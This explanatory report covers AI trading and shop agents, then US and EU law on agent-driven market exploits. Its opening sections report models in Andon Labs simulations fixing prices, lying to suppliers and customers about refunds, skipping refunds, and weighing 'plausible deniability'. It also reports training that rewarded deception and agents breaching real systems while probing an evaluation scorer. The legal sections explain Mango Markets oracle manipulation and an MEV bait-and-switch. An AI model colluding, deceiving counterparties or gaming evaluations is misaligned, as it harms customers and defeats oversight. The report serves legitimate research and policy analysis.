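The simulation also omits some of the costs of cheating customers. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty, which was correct under the simulation's rules. Real customers can dispute a card payment. If a dispute costs the seller $20, ignoring a $3.50 refund request costs more on average than paying it once more than 17.5 percent of ignored customers file a dispute.

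### Which models fix prices

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Inc. adds that the model lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds.

Later Claude models improved unevenly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors and showed none of their other deception. But in one game it raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent after reasoning that the rules didn't forbid coordination. When it turned down price-fixing deals, it usually cited the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. This difference could matter on a platform with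 weak enforcement, where a model that avoids collusion only to avoid a penalty has little reason not to collude. However, a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. DXRG found that its models chose coins by name but attributed their choices to market data.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five games in which Claude Fable 5 started every price agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other simulations inside the company, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about 10 percent of the time, so the evidence that Fable 5 is more inclined to collude is suggestive but not strong.

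Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its July games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times in September and rejected it every time. By contrast, GPT-6 Sol is the first GPT model that Andon Labs has caught deceiving suppliers.

### When a price agreement holds

Whether a cartel lasts depends mostly on how much its members value future profit. Suppose two equal sellers offer the same drink and customers buy from whoever is cheaper, as Andon Labs says Arena customers nearly always do. If both charge the monopoly price, which maximises their combined profit, they earn a total of π per period, or π/2 each.

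A seller who undercuts by a cent gets almost all of the profit π for one period. The other seller then permanently cuts its price to cost, and neither makes a profit again.

Let δ be the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period. Keeping the agreement is worth

π/2 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (2(1 − δ)).

Undercutting is worth π, so keeping the agreement is at least as good when 1/(2(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Two equal sellers can sustain the monopoly price if each values next period's profit at least half as much as this period's. With *n* sellers, each gets only 1/*n* of the profit by cooperating, so δ must be at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is two-thirds for three sellers.

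δ reflects the chance that the market will continue as well as the seller's patience. If there is only a 40 percent chance of another round, δ can't be above 0.4 and the two-seller agreement fails. But if agents check prices every few minutes, a period lasts a few minutes, and hardly any seller discounts profit over that time. Fast agents can also punish an undercutter before it has sold much. Both effects make collusion easier to sustain than it is between shopkeepers who look at each other's prices once a week.

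In the Arena, δ from one day to the next should be close to 1 for most of the year, so the condition is easy to meet, but the agreements still broke down. In July, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3 broke one.

The first cartel of that round suggests why. Inc. Russia reports that Sol persuaded its two rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, when the bottles cost $1.50. Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus matched Sol's price. Sol then asked management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement.

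Suppose customers bought 30 bottles a day in total. Under the agreement, each seller would make $6.50 a day (10 bottles at a margin of 65 cents). Sol would make $19.20 on the day it undercut the others, a gain of $12.70. If its rivals had responded by selling at cost, Sol would have lost $6.50 a day from then on, and the gain would have been gone within two days. But if they only match $2.14, Sol still makes $6.40 a day, ten cents less than under the agreement, and the gain lasts 127 days. Matching a one-cent cut is much too mild a punishment to keep a cartel together, although it also encourages another one-cent cut, which would hurt Sol as well.

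The formula assumes that the market has no known last day, but the Arena has one. On that day there is no future profit to protect, so each seller should undercut the others. If everyone expects this, they should also undercut each other the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day of the year. Real players rarely reason that far back, and the agents evidently didn't, since they kept forming cartels.

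Scoring also affects whether agents have a reason to collude. Vending-Bench scores each agent on its own balance, so a cartel that adds $1,000 to every account benefits every member. In a contest that pays only the winner, the same cartel wouldn't change the ranking. An agent would gain only by betraying the cartel or by joining some rivals against the others. Rank-based prizes could therefore reduce price-fixing among all entrants but reward agents for breaking promises. Vote swapping in the Moltbook hackathon was easier to sustain because neither side had to give up anything it wanted.

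### Coordination without messages

Agents may not need to communicate to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let GPT-4 agents set prices in simulated markets with two sellers. The agents couldn't message each other, and the prompts didn't mention collusion. Each agent saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Prices settled well above the competitive level.

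The wording of the prompt had a large effect on how agents set prices. One version told agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and another reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Agents given the first version set higher prices and wrote more about avoiding price wars. Neither version would look suspicious to an owner or a regulator.

High prices alone could mean that the agents were bad at pricing. The economists checked this by giving GPT-4 a market with no rival, where it found roughly the most profitable price, so incompetence is an unlikely explanation. However, coordination is easy in a market with two copies of one model, because each copy is likely to respond to the other as it would to itself.

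Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with open-source models in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Prices were 22 percent above the competitive level when the agents were alike and 10 percent above it when they differed in patience. Adding more sellers broke up the coordination. Both results fit the formula above, in which the least patient seller is the first to defect and each extra seller raises the δ needed to sustain collusion.

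This makes detection difficult on a live platform. An investigator can read the emails in which Arena agents agree on a price, but in the GPT-4 markets there was no agreement to find. Similar behaviour doesn't prove collusion either, since agents in DX Terminal Pro crowded into the same coins without communicating and without any evident plan to profit at others' expense.

### Training on whatever wins

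The Arena tests models after training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the effects of rewarding competitive success during training. They had models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, and trained the models on the versions the audiences preferred.

| Setting | Gain in success | Rise in bad conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
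| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These changes appeared even though the researchers explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

Deception can spread even if nobody wants it to. Suppose 10 percent of a model's pitches are deceptive, a deceptive pitch beats an honest one 55 percent of the time, and each new version of the model copies the previous version's mix of winning pitches. The deceptive share grows to 10.9 percent in the first new version and 22.6 percent in the tenth. An owner who looked only at sales would see a slight improvement and miss the growing deception.

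The percentages in the table are changes relative to a starting rate, so a rise of 188.6 percent could mean that disinformation went from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 20 to 58. El and Zou work at Stanford and don't run a platform that profits from the result, but their simulated customers never found out when a product was worse than promised. This leaves out the risk of losing later business, which is one of the main things that keeps real sellers honest.

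Still, the mechanism could operate on contest platforms without any formal training. If a leaderboard shows which agents won and owners copy the winners' prompts, whatever helped those agents win will spread, including lies nobody noticed. Andon Labs argues that the models in its own tests misbehaved because their training environment rewarded it. That explanation fits El and Zou's experiment, but it is a guess, because Andon Labs doesn't know how Anthropic trained its models.

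### Project Vend: real customers and real losses

Outside the simulation, Andon Labs' agents have mostly been too generous. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month in 2025. VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* (2025) quotes the instruction Claude was given, to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers. The Vending-Bench 2 prompt uses nearly the same words.

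The agent, Claudius, lost money. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that it sold engraved tungsten cubes, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and gave steep discounts when Anthropic's staff goaded it. A later vending machine, in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, had a second agent as its chief executive. It started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) notes that reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

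Real customers, some of them journalists testing the agent, could joke with it, invent stories and keep trying until something worked. The simulated customers complain about faulty goods, but they don't appear to put anything like this pressure on the agent. Operators of platforms that let the public talk to agents should therefore worry about people exploiting agents as well as agents exploiting people.

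Project Vend doesn't show that running a real shop makes agents honest, however. Its model was much older than those in the 2026 Arena rounds and had no rival to fix prices with. The staff also knew it was an experiment. To separate the effect of real money from that of a newer model, Andon Labs would have to run a recent model in the same office with the same instructions.

Andon Labs has continued to test agents in real businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in company offices, where agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers and paid the company for physical jobs such as restocking. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the project grew into shops and cafes within a year. For one shop, Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees.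 At $7,500 a month, rent alone would use up the $100,000 in about 13 months. By September 2026 the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot. Andon Labs' founders told Observer that they wanted to learn what such agents can handle more than to earn retail profits, and that they monitor every interaction.

### Would the same agents cheat on a live platform?

The models often identify the Arena as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Lying to a simulated wholesaler may be closer to bluffing in a card game than to fraud. The simulated suppliers also use bait-and-switch tactics, so distrust and hard bargaining look like part of the game.

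But the model's awareness that it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain the results. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to make it. If the model had thought that nothing in the simulation mattered, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect and allows misconduct that is harder to detect. The refusals might equally reflect training that covered fraud more thoroughly than pricing.

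Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told reporters that people can usually tell a game from real life but that nobody has shown that current models can. He benefits if his benchmark seems relevant, but the concern is reasonable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

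The prompt is a larger problem for the inference, because few sensible owners would tell an agent that only its bank balance counts. Some owners do give instructions nearly as narrow, such as the developer who told an Arena42 agent to maximise its leaderboard position. The Arena is fairly informative for those owners because it shows what a model does when nobody mentions limits, but it is much less informative about an agent whose owner has told it not to lie or fix prices.

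The evidence on whether such instructions work is mixed. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a separate test of models acting as managers, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model. In El and Zou's experiment, an instruction to be truthful didn't stop training from increasing deception. One possible explanation is that instructions work fairly well on a finished model but can't offset training that repeatedly rewards breaking them.

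Andon Labs could test much of this with little extra work by changing one thing at a time. It could add a rule against false quotes, have management impose fines on agents that break it, or replace the profit target with a request to run the business well. If lies and cartels nearly disappeared, the earlier results would mostly reflect the prompt and the lack of enforcement. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers consider their findings individual observations, not a firm basis for ranking models by reliability.

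Andon Labs also runs a contest with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent their own businesses and compete for profit. An early listing shows 15 businesses with 12 sales between them and a combined loss of $2,742. With so few customers, the agents have little opportunity to overcharge or to divide a market. Their emails to suppliers would be more useful than their profits for studying deception, because a false quote in an email would deceive a real person.

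## Mango Markets and the Ethereum bot case: when exploiting the rules is a crime

A false price quote in an email is plainly a lie, but a trader can also take money from an automated market without saying anything. US prosecutors have brought two criminal cases over such profits in federal court in the Southern District of New York. Avraham Eisenberg borrowed more than $100 million from the Mango Markets exchange after driving up the price of its token. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from trading bots on Ethereum. Judges have acquitted all three men of fraud, but prosecutors have appealed in Eisenberg's case.

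Both cases are relevant to AI agents, although neither involved a language model, because the defendants found inputs that a program accepted but its designers never expected. A profit-seeking agent might do the same. Much of the commentary comes from law firms and cryptocurrency advocates, who may gain clients or support from a broad reading of the rulings.

### Borrowing against an inflated price

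Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange that ran on blockchain programs and let users borrow against the value of their accounts. In 2022 Eisenberg used two accounts to take opposite sides of a large futures bet on MNGO, the exchange's own token. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges, which raised the price that Mango's software relied on. One of his accounts now showed an enormous paper profit. He borrowed other cryptocurrencies against it and withdrew them.

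Suppose a trader controls two accounts, and one sells the other a contract on 100 million tokens at 4 cents each. If the price rises to 40 cents, the buying account gains $36 million on paper and the selling account owes the same amount. If the exchange lends half of that gain, the trader can withdraw $18 million. When the price falls back to 4 cents, the gain is gone and nothing backs the loan. The trader can abandon both accounts, losing only the deposits in them and whatever it cost to push up the price. The users whose deposits funded the loan bear the loss.

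In April 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (using electronic communications in a scheme to get money by deception). The U.S. Department of Justice called the case its first for open-market manipulation in cryptocurrency. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that open-market manipulation consists only of trades, with no allegedly fraudulent statement. Prosecutors therefore sometimes argue that the trades themselves imply something false.

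### Why the judge undid the convictions

On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions, but only one of them because of what counts as fraud.

The two commodities convictions failed for improper venue, because an essential part of the crime must occur in the district where the trial is held. Eisenberg had been in Puerto Rico, and Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* quotes his lawyers' claim that "not a single act" of the alleged crimes took place in the New York district. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the two links to the district that prosecutors offered. A contractor for AscendEX, one of the exchanges where Eisenberg bought MNGO, had staff in Manhattan who helped identify the manipulation. An investor in Poughkeepsie, New York, had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO while the price was distorted.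 The judge found neither link sufficient.

A ruling on venue doesn't make the trades legal, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that the Justice Department could still prosecute Eisenberg again on those two charges. But goodcrypto's *MEV law after Avi Eisenberg's (partial) victory* points out that venue may be a recurring problem for prosecutors because blockchain networks have no single location. An agent makes the problem worse if its owner, its servers and the people who lose money are in different places.

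The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence didn't show that he had made a false representation to Mango Markets. Someone who applies for a bank loan usually tells the bank about their income and how they plan to repay, but Mango's software only calculated whether the account was worth enough to borrow against.

Prosecutors appealed, arguing that the judge "ignored critical evidence" and that his ruling would unsettle the traditional understanding of fraud, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), published on 26 November, relies on the ruling and mentions no decision on appeal, so the appeal was probably still pending then. If prosecutors win, the appeals court could restore the jury's wire fraud verdict without a new trial.

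### How trading bots lost $25 million

The Peraire-Bueno brothers' victims were running sandwich bots. These programs watch for large purchases that are waiting to go through, buy the same coin first, and sell it immediately after the purchase raises the price. Profit from controlling the order of transactions is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

Suppose a simple trading pool holds 100 ether and 1,000 coins, and somebody is about to spend 10 ether on coins. A bot that spends 10 ether on coins first, then sells them right after the other purchase, gets back about 11.8 ether before fees. The bot's gain comes at the expense of the other buyer, who gets fewer coins.

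Now suppose the expected purchase turns out to be a sale of 1,000 coins. The bot still spends its 10 ether first, but the sale crashes the price, and the bot's coins sell for only 2.4 ether. The seller receives 57.6 ether instead of the 50 it would have got without the bot, so the bot's loss of 7.6 ether goes to the seller.

The brothers arranged this kind of switch in April 2023. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* reports that they placed eight bait purchases, timed for when their own validator would propose the next block. (Validators are computers that take turns adding batches of transactions, called blocks, to the blockchain.) An intermediary called a relay normally keeps a block's contents sealed until the validator has signed a commitment to publish it. The brothers deliberately signed with faulty data, and the relay, which didn't check the signature properly, revealed the bots' planned trades.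 The Ethereum network rejected the resulting block. The brothers then published a different one that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with large sales.

The bots were left with nearly worthless coins. Ethereum automatically fined the brothers' validator 1 ether, then worth about $1,800. The brothers had gained almost 14,000 times that amount.

### The trial and the acquittal

According to prosecutors, the brothers used false information to gain access to private transactions and then altered them. Prosecutors also had plenty of evidence that the brothers expected trouble. Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial* lists two companies set up in advance, transfers through several wallets, refusals to return the money, and online searches such as "how to wash crypto".

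The defence argued that Ethereum has no central authority and that economic incentives guide its users' behaviour. If the fine was too small to prevent the scheme, the defence said, that was a flaw in the system. It also argued that the brothers had promised the bots' owners nothing and had merely outsmarted predatory software. In an earlier motion to dismiss the case, described in Mondaq's *From MIT To Federal Trial*, the brothers said that Ethereum's own rules allowed MEV.

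The jury couldn't agree after nearly four weeks, and the trial ended in a mistrial in November 2025. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers because prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement capable of influencing the person who receives it.

She considered the bait and the signature separately. The bait purchases carried no promise that they would be in any particular block, and they did go through less than a minute later. Posting a purchase publicly also doesn't mean agreeing to let a bot profit from it. Prosecutors hadn't shown that the signature was a promise to publish a valid block, since it could equally have meant that the validator would either publish the block or pay the penalty. The relay also never checked the faulty fields, so those fields didn't affect what it did.

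Clarke didn't approve of the scheme. Protos' *Code is Law* notes that her opinion leaves open whether the brothers' behaviour was moral or broke laws that prosecutors hadn't used. The charges didn't include computer hacking, for example.

This acquittal is probably final. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can't appeal when a judge acquits after a deadlocked jury, because winning the appeal would mean a second trial. Prosecutors could appeal in Eisenberg's case because his jury had reached a verdict.

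### Code, deception or written terms?

"Code is law" is the view that if an automated, decentralised system lets a transaction succeed, the transaction is within the rules. Its advantage is that traders can inspect the software before risking money, and courts don't have to guess which unwritten customs are binding. The owners of the sandwich bots also had weak grounds to complain about breaches of unwritten customs, since the traders they sandwiched had never agreed to it.

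But software contains mistakes, and this view would allow people to exploit any of them. It would allow validators to read sealed blocks by submitting bad signatures, which the relay's operator surely never intended, and it would entitle anyone who found a flaw in one of DX Terminal Pro's vaults to take the users' savings. The view also does little to defend Eisenberg against the manipulation charges, because the rules in Mango's software couldn't give him permission to distort prices on AscendEX. Neither judge adopted it. Both asked whether the defendant had made a false representation, and they treated the software as evidence of what the defendant's actions meant.

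Prosecutors took the opposite position, that deception is fraud even if the code permits it. A forged cheque is still forged if the bank clerk doesn't look at it. Without this principle, people could freely cheat anyone who had been careless. This worry is serious because, under Clarke's reasoning about the signature, a false input hasn't influenced a platform that doesn't check it, so the platforms with the weakest checks may get the least protection from fraud law.

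Prosecutors have to say exactly what the lie was, and it is hard to identify a false statement that the bait purchases communicated to the bots, even if the purchases feel like a trick. Protos reports that Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, feared that the prosecution's theory of the "honest validator" would let the government "impose its own code of conduct" on Ethereum. Coin Center has an obvious interest in keeping the government out, but the concern is fair, because people shouldn't go to prison for breaking a rule that nobody had written down.

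Clarke contrasted the brothers' conduct with spoofing, in which traders place orders they intend to cancel. Spoofing can be fraud because regulated markets prohibit it, so other traders can take an order as a sign of real supply or demand. She called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Steptoe suggests that clear exchange rules or binding terms might have brought the case closer to spoofing.

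Contest platforms can easily write such terms, and some have. Arbitrum's contest banned price manipulation and collusion, so an entrant who secretly planned to manipulate prices would have agreed to a rule they intended to break. That looks much more like a false promise than anything the brothers did. But terms can't settle every case. Breaking a contract isn't normally fraud if the person meant to keep it when they signed. Terms may also be vague or contradictory, as Circle's voting rules were. And if terms alone decided the matter, a company could largely choose which of its customers' actions were crimes.

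A platform's written terms are probably most useful when the alleged deception consists only of trades, because they help a court decide what a trade implies. A trader who explicitly lies can commit fraud even if the platform has no terms.

### When an agent finds the exploit

The courts in these two cases did not have to decide how the law applies when an agent chooses the exploit by itself, so the rest of this section is analysis, not settled law.

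In both prosecutions, the false statement was the hard part to prove. This may be easier with agents built on language models, because they negotiate in words. When Claude Opus 5.5 misquoted its soda price to a supplier in Vending-Bench, the statement was explicit and didn't have to be inferred from a trade. Agents can also be influenced by false statements in a way that the relay wasn't. A relay can't rely on a field it ignores, but an agent that reads a fake announcement and then sends money has arguably relied on the announcement.

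Intent becomes the harder problem because fraud requires a person who meant to deceive, and a program can't stand trial. Suppose an agent pushes up the price of a rarely traded token, tells a lender in writing that the gain reflects ordinary demand, and borrows $200,000 that it has no plan to repay. The lender relied on a false statement, but whether anyone committed a crime depends largely on what the agent's owner knew and wanted.

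An owner who ordered the exploit is in roughly the same position as someone who sent the message personally, even if the owner didn't choose the lender or write the message. The Peraire-Buenos' scheme depended on software, since the trades took about 12 seconds, and the judge didn't acquit the brothers on the ground that a program had made the trades. An instruction to find a lender that accepts inflated collateral and tell it whatever it wants to hear would be strong evidence of intent, much as the brothers' searches were.

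An owner who asked only for profit probably lacks the intent for fraud, because fraud requires a plan to deceive and giving a badly behaved agent a vague instruction is only careless. The main exception is wilful blindness. US courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. An owner who saw the agent lie to two lenders, told it to keep going and turned off its logs may be wilfully blind.

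It is harder to judge an owner who knows the odds of fraud but not which agent will commit it. If each of 100 agents has a 1 percent chance of defrauding someone, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. The owner can foresee this without wanting it. A manufacturer that sells a million cars also knows that some will kill people, but that knowledge alone doesn't make it a murderer. The comparison is weaker if the owner could easily have told the agents not to lie and chose not to because lying was profitable.

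For an owner who saw the exploit and kept the money, the timing of the discovery matters most. If the owner reads the false message before the lender pays and lets the loan go ahead, a prosecutor can argue that the owner joined the fraud while it was still happening. Finding out a week later doesn't create an intent that was missing when the agent sent the message. But an owner who then restarts the same agent with the same instructions can no longer claim to be surprised if it sends another false message to get the next loan.

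Keeping the money can be a separate crime, and prosecutors charged the Peraire-Buenos with conspiring to launder money and to receive stolen property. But such charges generally require the money to come from a crime. If nobody intended to defraud the lender, there may have been no underlying crime, even though the lender lost $200,000. The lender could still sue to get the money back, and regulators' rules on trading systems may apply without proof of an intent to deceive.

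Hiding the money would look bad for the owner, but it wouldn't necessarily fill this gap. The brothers' attempts to hide what they did suggested that they thought it was wrong, but Clarke still acquitted them because the prosecution had no false statement to go with the concealment. The agent's case does include a false statement, so a jury would probably ask when the owner first read it. The agent's logs may show this if they record when the owner opened them.

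## Financial, gambling and contract law: who answers for what an agent does

The law treats an agent as a tool, so responsibility for what it does usually falls on the owner, the broker or the platform. An owner can owe money for an agent's actions, or break a trading rule, without having meant to deceive anyone. How well the law protects other users depends mostly on what the agent trades. A broker must check an agent's order for listed US shares before it reaches the exchange, but there may be nobody with that duty when the agent buys memecoins on a blockchain.

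### Shares: the broker has to check

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). The rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed the customer's credit limit, orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) confirms that this applies to both computer-generated and manually entered orders. The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a broker can't rely on the limits in a customer's harness. The broker may use another company's software, but only if that company is independent of the customer.

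In 2012 a software fault at the broker Knight Capital sent out more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking its market access rule, even though Knight was the main victim of the fault.

The rule does less to protect the customer, because an agent with $5,000 in its account can lose it all through normal-sized orders that would each pass the broker's checks.

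Brokers have started to let customers use their own agents anyway. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) reports that Robinhood customers can connect other companies' agents, which then place trades themselves. The agent gets a separate account and can spend only what the customer deposits there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). This caps the loss, as Prediction Arena's isolated accounts do.

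The broker's duties to a customer whose agent trades badly are less clear. In June 2026, seven Democratic members of Congress wrote to the SEC about disclaimers in which brokers deny that they "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" customers' agents. The members asked whether using an outside agent reduces the broker's duties and when an agent's developer would have to register (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They wanted answers by 31 July, but no reply from the SEC appears to be public.

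Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or the SEC's rules, so a broker can't use a disclaimer to remove its duty to check orders. But the duty to act in a customer's best interest applies when a broker recommends something. If the agent chose the shares and the broker recommended neither the shares nor the agent, that duty may not apply.

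Regulators' newest statements mostly repeat that existing rules still apply. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in March 2026 that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium" (Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI*). An executive of FINRA, the body that polices US brokers, told a conference in October that firms' supervisory duties "don't change because of AI" (IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*). FINRA has also warned that agents may act beyond the authority their users gave them, according to Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026). However, that guidance concerns agents that firms use in their own business, and a broker knows much less about an agent that a customer built at home. Interactive Brokers, a large US online broker, admits that monitoring customers whose agents trade by themselves is still a major challenge, according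 to VietTimes.

### Event contracts and cryptocurrencies

The market access rule doesn't cover futures or the event contracts on prediction markets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates both and treats event contracts as swaps, which only a registered exchange may offer to the public. Mondaq's *Reading The Tea Leaves* (2026) reports that Polymarket paid a $1.4 million penalty in 2022 for operating without registration and received approval for a US exchange in November 2025. Kalshi has had approval since 2020.

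An agent often trades on such an exchange directly, without a broker. CFTC staff (2025) acknowledged that this leaves a gap in the work brokers usually do, including identity and money-laundering checks. On 3 December 2026, the agency proposed rules to close the gap. It has no rules specifically for AI agents yet, but its chairman, Michael Selig, said in May that it might regulate how exchanges and other supervised firms use AI (Corso (2026), in *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*).

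Cryptocurrency trades fall under different rules depending on whether the customer borrows. Since 2010, the CFTC has been able to regulate leveraged trades by ordinary customers as if they were futures, unless the customer actually receives the asset within 28 days. National Law Review's *Lack of "Clarity" Leads to CFTC Rulemaking Efforts* reports that Congress failed to pass a broader law, the CLARITY Act. The CFTC concedes that uncertainty about its rules has contributed to the use of offshore platforms, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Seeks Comments on Proposed Framework for Retail Crypto Asset Trading*.

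Federal law regulates memecoin trading only lightly when the customer pays in full. SEC staff said in 2025 that typical memecoins aren't securities. The CFTC can act against fraud and manipulation in memecoin markets, but it has no general power to license them.

| What the agent trades | Who must check its orders | Federal rule on trading with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Listed US shares | The broker | Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(1): illegal if the purpose is to create a misleading appearance of active trading |
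| Futures and event contracts | The exchange, and a broker if there is one | Commodity Exchange Act, section 4c(a): bans wash sales |
| Cryptocurrencies without leverage | Often nobody | No specific ban; CFTC Rule 180.1 covers intentional or reckless manipulation |

In September 2026 the SEC exempted some blockchain markets for tokenised shares from registering as exchanges, but only if the market controls who may trade. Mondaq's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* notes that tokens that track a share without giving holders the same rights don't qualify. A contest like *Agents of Wall Street* could therefore fall inside or outside the exemption depending on which tokens its agents buy.

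### When running other people's money requires registration

A platform that trades for its users may need one or more US registrations:

- investment adviser, if it gets paid to advise on securities or choose them for customers
- commodity trading advisor, if it does the same for futures, swaps or leveraged cryptocurrencies
- commodity pool operator, if it combines customers' money to trade those products
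- money transmitter, if it holds customers' funds and can send them on.

Small businesses can often use an exemption. Software that only carries out a user's choices also gets lighter treatment. SEC staff said in April 2026 that they wouldn't object if some interfaces for trading crypto securities operated without broker registration. One condition, according to Mondaq's *SEC Outlines Time-Limited Path Forward For Crypto User Interface Providers*, is that the software exercises no discretion over the user's trades. Agents fail this condition because they decide what to buy.

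It is harder to say who exercises the discretion. A user who writes the strategy and runs the harness at home is arguably managing their own money with a complicated tool. In DX Terminal Pro, DXRG wrote the shared prompt, chose the model and operated the vaults, which looks much more like managing customers' accounts. DXRG's best defence would be that memecoins are neither securities nor futures, so the adviser rules don't apply.

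That defence would be weaker if all the users had pooled their money in one account run by one agent. In *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court held that an investment in a common enterprise is a security if investors expect profits from other people's efforts. Shares in a pool could meet that test even if the pool held only memecoins. DXRG's case is different because its users have separate vaults and settings.

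### Europe, the UK and Asia

The European Union's main trading law, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading broadly. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) describes it as trading in which a computer automatically sets individual parameters of an order, such as timing, price or quantity. Trading by language-model agents easily meets this definition. Article 17 of MiFID II requires investment firms that trade this way to test their systems, apply limits to orders before sending them, and tell regulators that they use algorithmic trading.

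Article 12 of an accompanying regulation, RTS 6, requires a kill switch that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. This works well on an exchange where orders wait for a match, but it doesn't reverse completed trades or sell what the agent has bought. If an agent's token swap on a blockchain completes in a few seconds, there may be no order left to cancel.

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published guidance in February 2026 that is relevant to AI. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* reports that firms should watch for small changes that add up to a material change nobody has tested. DXRG's 24 prompt revisions support this advice, because moving one sentence about fees changed how often its agents traded. The guidance isn't binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms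 to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. These duties mostly fall on investment firms, so a person running one agent at home normally has none of them.

The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires companies to get authorisation before they run a trading platform, hold customers' crypto-assets or manage their portfolios. Article 91 bans market manipulation, and Article 92 requires professional intermediaries to look for it. The ban applies to assets that are traded on an authorised platform, or that someone has applied to have traded on one, so a memecoin that trades only in a blockchain pool can fall outside it.

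The EU's AI Act adds little for someone who loses money to a trading agent, because the rules that might apply don't require anyone to repay the loss. Its list of high-risk uses includes judging a person's creditworthiness and pricing their life insurance, but not trading. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those with the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks. An agent that emails a human supplier would generally have to reveal that it is an AI.

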